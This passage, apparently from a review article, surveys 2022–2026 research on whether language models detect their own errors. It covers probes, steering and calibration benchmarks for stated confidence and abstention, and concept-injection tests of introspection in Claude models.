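Most of the causal evidence comes from Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who borrow a distinction from research on human decisions. In first-order theories, the signal that produces a choice also determines the confidence in it. In second-order theories, a partly separate process evaluates the choice afterwards. Kumaran compares this to recall and recognition. Someone who can't recall the right name may say a wrong one but still recognise that it is wrong.

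In a language model, the first-order signal is the token probability. Even the most probable answer might have a probability of only 30%, which is a good reason to expect an error. But if the model always outputs its most probable answer, this signal never favours a different one. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) conclude from this, in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, that a purely first-order model can't detect its own errors. That is too strong, since a low probability is evidence of a likely error. A second-order signal could go further and rate the chosen answer below an alternative.

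Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions and stated its confidence in each answer. In a new prompt, it was given the question with its own answer and judged whether the answer was right. It then answered again. Gemma always gave its most probable output, so random sampling could not explain a better second answer.

Gemma's first answers were right 75.5% of the time. It endorsed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, so more than 80% of the answers it rejected were wrong, as were about 18% of those it endorsed. Its accuracy rose to 79.2% on the second attempt.

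Gemma was better at rejecting wrong answers that the experimenters had supplied than at rejecting its own. Its sensitivity (d′), which is zero for a model that can't tell right answers from wrong ones, was 1.67 for its own answers, 2.57 for plausible substitutes and 5.08 for unrelated ones. Gemma's own errors may be harder for it to detect because they are the answers it found most plausible.

### The signal after the answer

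Kumaran and colleagues looked for an evaluation of the answer at the newline that follows it in the prompt. Tokens in these models cannot attend to later tokens, so activity at the newline can depend on the question and answer but not on the later instruction to check the answer. The researchers trained probes on this activity and compared the probes' predictions with the best predictions from the model's outputs, such as its token probabilities and stated confidence.

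| AUROC for predicting | Behavioural signals | Newline probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's verdict on all its answers | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| Gemma's verdict on its wrong answers | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether Gemma changes a wrong answer | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether the changed answer is right | 0.475 | 0.614 |

Among wrong answers, token probability alone predicted Gemma's verdict no better than chance (AUROC 0.481), while stated confidence predicted it much better. Gemma's verdicts therefore reflect something other than how probable the answer was when Gemma generated it.

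The figure of 0.958 measures how well the probe predicts which errors Gemma will flag, not how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. If the activity at the newline represents a wrong answer as correct, Gemma may endorse the answer, and the probe will correctly predict that it does. The result is good evidence that Gemma's verdict is largely settled before it processes the instruction to check, but not that Gemma has accurate information about its errors that it fails to report.

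The last row of the table shows a harder test. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged and 27% of those it had endorsed, but only about a third of the new answers in each group were right. The behavioural signals could not predict which changes would produce a correct answer, and the probe predicted this only slightly better than chance.

The probe did better in other settings. It reached 0.774 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.862 for Gemma on part of MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. It reached 0.813 to 0.858 when the experimenters supplied the wrong answers. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that it then had more varied examples to learn from. The task may also be easier, because Gemma can often correct a substituted answer by giving the answer it would have given anyway.

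### Moving and removing the signal

To test whether Gemma uses the activity at the newline, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the initial vectors of the answer's tokens with averages. This almost abolished Gemma's ability to judge its answers, with d′ falling from 1.17 to 0.09 in a sample of 1,000 questions. When they then restored the original activation only at the newline in layer 30, d′ rose to 0.89, recovering 74% of the loss.

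Restoring the token after the newline had no effect at any layer, although a probe could predict Gemma's verdict about as well from that token as from the newline. Both tokens contain the information, but the test gives evidence that Gemma can use it only from the newline.

Gemma can use sources other than the newline to detect errors. Replacing the newline's activation with an average had almost no effect when the rest of the prompt was intact. Doing the same to the last token of the answer severely disrupted error detection at early and middle layers. At layer 27, d′ was 0.82 when only the answer token's activation was replaced and 0.31 when both were replaced. The two positions therefore seem to carry partly redundant copies of the evaluation.

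Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, had earlier traced stated confidence to the same position. They asked whether a model computes its confidence when asked for it or has already stored an evaluation by then. In their main experiments, Gemma 3 27B chose a category such as "Almost certain" for each answer, without reasoning first.

Researchers averaged Gemma's activations on high-confidence answers, subtracted the average on low-confidence ones, and steered the model with the resulting direction. Steering at the newline raised or lowered Gemma's stated confidence, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. At the last token before the rating, the effect peaked later, at layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token after the newline had no effect.

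They also copied the newline's activation from a question where Gemma had low confidence into one where it had high confidence. Gemma's stated confidence went down, even though the question and answer in the prompt hadn't changed. Copying in the opposite direction raised it. These changes were larger than the disruption from copying between two questions with similar confidence, so inserting activity from an unrelated question can't fully explain them.

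Finally, they blocked attention between chosen positions, using a short prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9. When the last token could not attend to the newline, the rating changed in up to 21% of cases. When it could not attend to the question and answer, the rating changed in about 10% of cases, no more than when an irrelevant token was blocked. This supports the idea that the model retrieves a stored evaluation, though most ratings stayed the same even when the newline was blocked. In the longer prompt with categories, blocking attention to the newline had no effect, perhaps because the more than one hundred tokens of instructions in between could pass the information on.

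Activity at the newline explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 10% for a combination of six measures based on token probability. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that stated confidence reflects a richer evaluation of the answer. However, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well than the average token log-probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75. Some of the additional information must therefore be about something other than whether the answer is right.

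### Deciding whether to answer

A confidence signal could also control whether a model answers at all. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions, and it got 63.7% right. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and told the model to choose it if no answer was clearly correct. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the others right.

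GPT-4o's confidence in the first round, which researchers calculated from token probabilities and rescaled to match its accuracy, was the best predictor of whether it would abstain. The effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its topic or the availability of relevant text. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

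To test for a causal effect, they steered Gemma 3 27B with a direction that distinguished confident from unconfident trials. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest steering towards low confidence, and on 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence.

This is strong evidence that the direction controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it represents reliability. Kumaran and colleagues built the direction by ranking trials by the difference between Gemma's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the abstention option. The direction therefore partly encodes a preference for abstaining, and steering against that preference should reduce abstention whether or not Gemma has estimated its chance of being right. Their finding that 67% of the effect works through confidence has the same problem, because the confidence measure used there includes the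 probability of abstaining.

The accuracy figures also suggest that Gemma was rather poor at skipping the questions it would have got wrong. Its answers were right 53.7% of the time when it answered 93% of the questions, and 59.2% of the time when it answered only a third of them.

Abstention also depends on the wording of the prompt. In another experiment, the researchers told models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold. With the prompt used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases and chose one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. This suggests that Gemma can follow such a policy, but not with every reasonable wording of it.

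### Recognising a name

A model might also decline to answer because it doesn't recognise the subject of the question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find directions that indicate whether a model recognises an entity, such as an athlete or a film, as one it can recall facts about. They found these directions in a base model, but steering with them also changed how often the chat version refused to answer. They suggest that later training reused a mechanism the base model already had.

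The directions also affected the attention heads that normally carry facts about an entity to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Recognizing an entity may therefore influence both whether a model tries to answer and how well it retrieves the fact.

A mechanism like this could lead a model to invent answers if it failed. Suppose a chat model declines by default if asked when a bridge opened, but recognising the bridge's name suppresses the refusal. The model would decline to answer about a bridge it didn't recognise. If it recognised the name but had never learned the opening date, recognition could still suppress the refusal, and the model would generate a plausible year. Familiarity with a name is a useful sign that the model knows a fact about the bridge, but it doesn't show whether a particular answer is right.

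### Being right and standing by an answer

A signal that controls behaviour may predict accuracy poorly. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this by comparing how well the same confidence score predicts whether a model's answer is correct and whether the model commits to it. Models answered a question and rated their confidence. Later, they saw their answer again and chose either to commit to it and have it shown to a fictional user, or to say "I don't know".

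In four models that answered two sets of questions without reasoning, the categories of stated confidence predicted abstention better than they predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.05 to 0.26 higher. Token probability predicted both about equally well in most cases. It also predicted correctness better than the stated categories did, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.53 to 0.65.

The difference between the two AUROCs could arise even if stated confidence were a perfect estimate of accuracy. Suppose a model gives half its answers 90% confidence and half 60%, is right exactly that often, and abstains whenever its confidence is below 75%. Its confidence predicts abstention with an AUROC of 1 but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.70, because some of the 90% answers are wrong and many of the 60% answers are right.

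To rule out that stated confidence is only token probability plus noise, Kumaran removed the part of it that token probability could predict. If the remainder were noise, it would predict neither abstention nor correctness. It predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not correctness, at 0.49. Stated confidence therefore seems to partly reflect a tendency to stand by an answer largely regardless of whether it is correct. This assumes that token probability captures almost all the information about correctness that stated confidence contains.

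That assumption is less safe for models that reason before answering. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability did in four of the seven reasoning-model comparisons where both were available. Stated confidence still predicted abstention better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of reasoning model and question set, but the explanation is less certain for these models.

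Activity in Gemma 4 31B showed a similar separation. Just after the answer and before any mention of abstention, a probe could predict with an AUROC of 0.94 whether Gemma would later abstain, while the best probe for correctness reached about 0.66. At the end of the question, the figures were 0.68 for abstention and 0.53 for correctness, so most of this information appeared only once there was an answer to evaluate.

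Kumaran then removed the part of the stated-confidence direction that it shared with the token-probability direction. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence along the remainder made it abstain more often. Steering along the part specific to token probability also changed how often it abstained, so both signals can influence whether the model abstains. He didn't attempt this separation in Gemma 3 because its two directions were too similar.

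These results only partly support the idea that a model has an estimate of its own reliability. Gemma has an internal signal that develops after it answers and helps control what it says and does next. That signal contains some information about accuracy, but it is more closely related to whether Gemma will keep that answer.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

If a model's activations contain information about accuracy that its stated confidence leaves out, it may be possible to correct that confidence without retraining the model. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tried this in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured a model's accuracy on each question by sampling 50 answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the predictions of a probe that read the activations before the answer began had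 a correlation of 0.80 with this accuracy.

They trained another probe to predict the confidence that the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem. The two probes' directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. (A cosine of 1 means that two directions are the same, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they are opposite.)

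A low cosine doesn't prove that the two quantities are unrelated. If activity along two perpendicular directions tends to rise and fall together, probes that read those directions will make correlated predictions. The cosine also depends on the method used to find the directions. When Miao and Ungar used the difference between the average activations on high and low examples, the cosine for accuracy and stated confidence rose to 0.26 at layer 21.

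It dropped as low as −0.63 when the prompt asked the model both to rate its confidence and to solve the problem. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination". However, the prompt asked for the rating first, and they generally took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had done any reasoning. The change therefore seems to come from asking for both tasks together.

The correction first uses a probe to estimate how likely the model is to solve the problem. It then steers the model along the stated-confidence direction, with a strength chosen to make the model state roughly that probability. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, this lowered the calibration error from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points in Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen.

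The improvement confirms that the activations contain useful information about accuracy, but an outside procedure reads that information and sets the steering strength. A user could get much the same benefit by reading the probe's estimate directly. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model can use the information on its own.

### Circuits that raise stated confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that make models overstate their confidence. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered factual questions, then rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, the researchers made a second version of the prompt with the correct answer in its place. They focused on cases where the model was confident in its wrong answer and less confident when the correct one replaced it.

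The researchers measured the model's preference for high ratings as the average logit of six high numbers minus the average of six low ones. They then estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the difference between the two prompts. The 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, alone reproduced about 70% or more of the effect, and keeping more connections raised this above 85%. Removing the most important connections eliminated 74 to 79% of the preference for high ratings. The components that mattered most were in the middle and later layers, and in Qwen most of them were feed-forward layers.

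Intervening on ten of these components improved calibration on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity. Steering them reduced Qwen's calibration error from 0.492 to 0.111, and replacing their activity with an average reduced Llama's from 0.570 to 0.018.

But ratings can be perfectly calibrated without being informative, like those of Model A, which gave every answer the same confidence. If a model is right 20% of the time and always gives 20% as its confidence, its Brier score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Llama's score after the replacement was almost the same, at 0.161. The circuits clearly raise stated confidence, but these scores don't show that suppressing them helps users tell which answers are wrong.

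Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes on the activations of an 8-billion-parameter model while it reasoned about future events. The probes' estimates were substantially better calibrated than the model's stated probabilities, and the same was true in two GLM models. The probes had an advantage, however, because they were trained on thousands of forecasts already marked right or wrong. Rescaling the stated probabilities with the same data would probably remove some of the difference.

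Sarfati and colleagues also found that the forecasts were largely fixed before the reasoning began. When they forced a model to answer immediately, a single pass largely recovered the answer and confidence it would have given after reasoning. Using the spread of these early answers to decide which questions needed more reasoning cut the number of generated tokens by 30 to 47% without reducing accuracy.

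### Signals about the context

Internal signals could also help with the garbled guidebook page, if they reflected whether a passage is right. Liu and colleagues tested this in *LLM Microscope* by giving models a correct passage, a version with the right answer replaced by a wrong one, or an unrelated passage. They then calculated a score from the models' activations:

$$\Psi = \text{ECS} - \lambda\,\text{PKS}$$

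The external context score (ECS) measures how similar the model's final activations are to those of the context tokens it attends to most. The parametric knowledge score (PKS) measures how much the feed-forward layers change the model's predictions. The constant λ puts the two scores on the same scale. A high Ψ suggests that the model is relying on the passage, and a low Ψ suggests that it is relying on stored knowledge.

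This score distinguished correct passages from incorrect ones significantly better than the models' own confidence ratings did. But the test compares two passages for the same question. A user who has only one passage would need to know what score to expect from a correct one.

All six models were also less accurate with an incorrect passage than with none, even though their activations contained some sign of whether the passage was correct. Llama 3 8B answered 70.8% of the questions correctly with no passage, 88.8% with a correct passage and 35.8% with an incorrect one.

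Sarfati and colleagues tested whether probes could detect the influence of a source that the model's written reasoning didn't reveal. They removed articles from the forecaster's prompt and measured how much the forecast changed. In 23% of the cases where an article had a large influence, the forecast changed but the reasoning did not. The size of the forecast change had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the change in the probes' activity and 0.22 with the change in the reasoning. The probes also predicted the direction of the forecast change in 84% of cases.

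These probes can therefore help an observer see how much weight a source received, as the context heads do in knowledge conflicts. A source can receive a lot of weight even if it is wrong.

### Transfer to new questions

If a probe detects a general signal that an answer is right, it should work on kinds of questions it was not trained on. The components that produce stated confidence do seem fairly general. In the circuits that Zhao and colleagues found, eight of Qwen's top ten components for PopQA were also in the top ten for two other collections.

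Miao and Ungar made a steering direction from mathematics problems and tested it on trivia questions. Llama's average stated confidence went from 6.0% at the most negative steering strength to 76.5% at the most positive. Qwen's went only from 52.7% to 64.3% over the same range.

These results concern how a model expresses confidence, and the evidence is more limited for signals of whether it is right. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran and colleagues report that the signal for detecting errors transferred between trivia and MNLI, but the directions that predicted whether Gemma could correct an error did not match across the two tasks (cosine similarity of at most 0.027). The probes that Bae and colleagues trained to detect conflicts over facts also mostly failed on conflicts over code. Someone who trains a correctness probe on trivia would therefore need labelled examples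 from any new task before relying on the probe there.

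## How well stated confidence matches correctness

Most users can't train a probe on a model's activations, so they have to ask the model how sure it is. Surveys compare many models' stated confidence with how often their answers are right.

### P(True) and P(IK)

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) is an influential early Anthropic study of models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probability the largest model gave an option closely matched how often options with that probability were right. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. It got worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options, because the model chose "none of the above" too rarely.

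For open questions, they used two measures. For one of them, P(True), a model answered a question and was then given the question and its answer in a new prompt, which asked whether the answer was true or false. P(True) is the probability the model gave to the letter for "true". It was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% when the prompt contained no examples. Adding 20 examples made it reasonably well calibrated, and answers with a P(True) above 50% were then much more likely to be right than answers in general. On short-answer tasks, showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them also helped.

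P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the model's estimate, before it proposes an answer, of how likely it is to answer a question correctly. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question, added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict the share that were right. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the target was two-thirds. The table shows how well the model predicted its own accuracy on other tasks after training on TriviaQA alone and after training on the first four tasks together. Neither training set included GSM8K.

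| Task | AUROC, trivia only | Brier, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia, the model ranked arithmetic problems well by how likely it was to answer them correctly, but its probabilities for them were badly calibrated. On LAMBADA, it gave almost every question a low P(IK), its estimated probability of knowing the answer. Its Brier score there was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always assigning 50%.

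P(IK) rose when the prompt included relevant source material or a hint for solving a math problem, although the training had used questions alone.

Users would not normally see either measure, because P(True) is a token probability and P(IK) comes from an added output. Kadavath and colleagues also tried training models to write their confidence as a percentage, but dropped the approach when early experiments showed no major gains.

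### Thirty models and ten tasks

A much broader survey, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared stated confidence with internal measures in 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. Each model answered questions and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. In eight of the ten tasks, the model chose from fixed options, so the internal measure was the probability of the option it chose. In the other two, the model wrote its own answers, so the researchers sampled five answers, grouped those with the same meaning and measured how widely the model's probability was spread over the groups.

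The ratings were assessed in three ways. Association is whether stated and internal confidence rise and fall together from question to question. Agreement in size is whether the two are close in value. Calibration is whether stated confidence matches how often the answers are correct. Suppose a model gives three answers token probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and rates its confidence in them as 8, 9 and 10 out of 10. The association is perfect, but the sizes don't agree, because each rating, as a fraction of 10, is 0.3 higher than the token probability.

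On individual questions in the fixed-option tasks, the average correlation between stated and internal confidence was only 0.135. Averaging within each combination of model, task and prompt first raised the correlation to 0.48. Stated confidence therefore gives some indication of which models and tasks have high internal confidence, but very little indication of internal confidence in a particular answer.

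For written answers, the correlation depended on the task. Across ten instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.59 on TriviaQA and from −0.02 to 0.25 on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage.

Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a lossy channel. If a model has internal confidence of 0.6 in one answer and 0.95 in another but rates both 9, nobody can recover the difference from the ratings. More varied ratings preserve the order of the answers, and models that gave them tended to have higher association. But those models' ratings also tended to be further from their token probabilities.

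Stated confidence can be useful for ranking answers even when it is imprecise. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 nano and chose one by vote. Simple majority voting was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting the votes by three levels of stated confidence raised this to 75.3%, and weighting them by confidence ratings from 0 to 10 raised it to 78.3%. Asking for confidence also changed the prompt, which could account for part of the gain.

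### Near-maximum confidence

When a model gives nearly every answer the same confidence rating, the ratings carry almost no information about which answers are correct. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven models 524 trivia questions and told them to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. On average, 91.7% of the ratings were 95% or higher, although most of the models answered only 59 to 76% of the questions correctly. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B never gave a rating below 50%.

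AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, so the ratings distinguished correct from incorrect answers slightly better than chance. Nearly all of this improvement over chance came from the few answers that received a lower rating. Relabelling the ratings can't separate correct from incorrect answers among the rest, just as it can't for Model A's identical ratings.

Larger models vary more in how well their confidence matches correctness. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 20 frontier models on tasks covering areas such as learning, attention and social cognition. Some were confident about almost everything, some withdrew their answers almost indiscriminately, and others responded selectively to their own errors. The more accurate models were mostly worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, possibly because the errors they still make are harder to spot.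 Size had no consistent effect on self-assessment, which got worse with size in Qwen models, improved in GPT-5.4 models and stayed level in Gemma models.

### Changing the rating without changing the knowledge

Remarks that contain no information about a question can change a model's confidence in its answer. Zhang and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by putting short remarks before the questions. Some remarks criticised the model's previous answers, some praised them, and others were irrelevant, such as one about discussing philosophy with a toaster. Another version of the prompt told the model to report the probabilities from its final layer.

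| Added text | Average stated confidence (0 to 10) | Correlation with token probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Instruction to report probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

All three kinds of remark, even criticism, raised stated confidence and made it a less reliable indicator of token probability. The instruction to report probabilities did not significantly change stated confidence or how reliably it indicated token probability.

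The confidence that base models state also depends on the scores in their prompt examples. These models need worked examples to learn the answer format, and each example includes a confidence score. When the two examples had the same score, the models' ratings varied less. High example scores pushed the ratings towards 8 to 10. The best results came from two close but different scores, such as 5 and 6.

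The wording of a confidence prompt can even lower accuracy. When Cacioli replaced percentages with ten categories from "No chance" to "Almost certain", accuracy fell below 5% for five of the seven models. The prompt told the models to classify their confidence in "the answer above" before they had given one, so they may have rated their confidence without answering the question.

Instruction tuning also affects calibration. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, the average calibration error of stated confidence was 0.287 in tuned models and 0.191 in base models. Kadavath and colleagues had seen a similar problem in the token probabilities of models tuned with human feedback, but the same softmax temperature, 2.5, largely fixed it on three sets of questions. This suggests that tuning had mainly made the probabilities too extreme and left much of their information intact.

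### ConfidenceBench

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested larger commercial models on 200 private multiple-choice questions written for the study. Some involved spatial reasoning or precise calculation. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models answered every question three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100. They were told that 25 meant a random guess among the four options.

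The main measure was the Brier score. Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence would score 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875, and five models did worse. The table shows those five, three of the best models and a human volunteer. The last column shows the score each would get by always stating their overall accuracy as their confidence.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score if always stating overall accuracy |
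|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
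| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The comparison with a random guesser is misleading because even a perfectly calibrated model can score worse than the guesser. A model that is right 55% of the time and always states 55% scores about 0.247. The guesser scores better because it is usually wrong, which makes its correctness easier to predict. By the fairer standard in the last column, the ratings of Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash added some information. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored much better by repeating a single suitable number. Nearly all its ratings were either close to 25% or above 80%.

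The best models did well by either standard. They outscored the human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, by 0.002, but so small a gap means little with only one volunteer. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. On the unknowable questions, the better models tended to state 25% confidence but were right more often.

GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 with low reasoning effort to 0.117 with standard effort, but was slightly worse, at 0.121, with high effort.

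### Charts and open conjectures

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested newer models on 34 questions about charts and tables, each in three versions.

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.1% | 97.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.1% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 96.1% | 89.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 95.1% | 93.6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 94.1% | 88.7% |
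| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 97.8% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was clearly overconfident, while most other models were somewhat underconfident. These averages don't show whether a model was less confident when it was wrong. Sánchez reports that models searching folders of financial documents, a harder test, stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. That test had only 41 questions, and an audit found that several of its conclusions depended on how the automatic grader marked answers.

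The results for GPT-5.6 Sol look very different on unsolved mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and give a probability for each. The model then worked on them for about three weeks, with internet access and several instances of itself. The researchers excluded 13, mostly because they were already solved or poorly stated. A proof-checking program verified the solutions, though some proofs assumed geometric facts that the program could not yet express.

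| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated probability | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

The model expected to solve about 54 of the 87 conjectures and solved nine. Its calibration error over the five bands was 0.513.

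The share of conjectures solved rises with the stated probability, apart from the last band, which has only one conjecture. The AUROC was 0.714. A mathematician who tried only the 17 conjectures rated 75% or higher would have got four solutions, a success rate of 23.5%, compared with 7.1% for the other 70.

Relabelling could in principle correct the numbers and keep the useful ranking, but nine solutions are too few to do this reliably, especially since some came from closely related proofs. Selection may also explain part of the overconfidence. A model that lists problems it predicts it will solve will tend to include those whose difficulty it has underestimated, so the overconfidence might be smaller on conjectures someone else chose.

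GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was within a percentage point of its accuracy on the charts but 51 points too high on the conjectures, though the two studies used different versions of the model. Good calibration on one task is therefore weak evidence that a model will be well calibrated on another.

### Comparison with token probabilities

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian and colleagues, 2023) studied models tuned with human feedback. According to Cacioli's summary in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), these models' stated confidence could be better calibrated than their token probabilities, though it was still too high when researchers simply asked for it. The better calibration of stated confidence fits the finding by Kadavath and colleagues that such tuning makes token probabilities too extreme.

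Later results only partly support the claim. In the tuned models that Zhang and colleagues tested, stated confidence and token probability had almost identical calibration errors (0.287 and 0.286). In base models, token probability had a lower error than stated confidence (0.13 to 0.14, compared with 0.191). These figures come from separate analyses, so the comparison is approximate.

Token probabilities usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. In Gemma 3 4B, Cacioli measured an AUROC of 0.554 for stated confidence and 0.701 for the entropy of the first answer token. Kumaran and colleagues found a smaller difference in Gemma 3 27B. The best evidence for stated confidence comes from the reasoning models that Kumaran tested, where it did better than token probabilities in just over half the comparisons.

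Rescaling can often correct badly calibrated token probabilities. But many commercial models don't provide token probabilities, so their users may have only the stated confidence.

### A missing signal or a poor readout

When a model states 95% confidence in a wrong answer, it may have no internal sign of the error, or it may have one and fail to report it. Stated confidence alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because both produce the same rating.

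If a different prompt gives a better result, at least some information was available. If no prompt helps, the information may be missing, or the researchers may not have found the right wording.

Measurements inside the model provide a more direct test. Gemma 3 4B gave near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its answers to the trivia questions Cacioli asked. Probes trained on its activations separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.619 to 0.837, depending on the layer and token. The ratings on these questions were therefore poor mostly because they didn't reflect information present in the activations. As with other probes, this doesn't show that the model itself can use that information.

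Cacioli draws a similar conclusion about the seven models in *Verbal Confidence Saturation*, on weaker evidence. The models' average stated confidence in a question correlated at 0.50 with the question's difficulty, which he takes as a sign of information that the ratings fail to convey. But the average is computed from those ratings, so the correlation shows that they contain some information when pooled across models, not that the models hold more internally.

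Outside researchers can't train probes on GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI doesn't give them access to its activations. Its overconfidence about the conjectures could well come from a missing internal signal. Khaitan and colleagues report that the model repeatedly treated a plausible way of simplifying a problem as a full proof. It may have been unable to detect the remaining obstacle until it tried to finish the argument.

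## Tests of whether models can observe and adjust their own states

When a model says it is sure of an answer, nobody can check this directly against what happened inside it. Researchers can instead set or measure an internal state themselves, ask the model about it, and check whether its report is correct.

### Concept injection

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used a technique called concept injection to set internal states in nine Claude models. To make a vector for a word such as "bread", he gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded the residual stream just before the reply. He then subtracted the average activity for other words to isolate what was particular to bread.

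Next, he added a multiple of this vector to the residual stream at one layer while the model responded to a different prompt. In that prompt, he told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

A trial counts as a success if the model first says that it detects an injected thought and then names the right concept. The order matters because a strong enough "bread" vector will make a model write about bread whether or not it has detected anything, and the model could then infer from its own text that something was odd. A model that reports the injected thought at the start of its reply hasn't yet written any text that it could infer this from.

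Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Claude Opus 4 did about as well, and the other models mostly did worse. Opus 4.1 was best at detecting abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

A report from a detector like this is strong evidence of an injection, but the lack of a report is only weak evidence that there wasn't one. If half of all trials contain an injection, and a model reports 20% of those injections and never gives a false alarm, then 44% (0.4/0.9) of the trials without a report still contain an injection.

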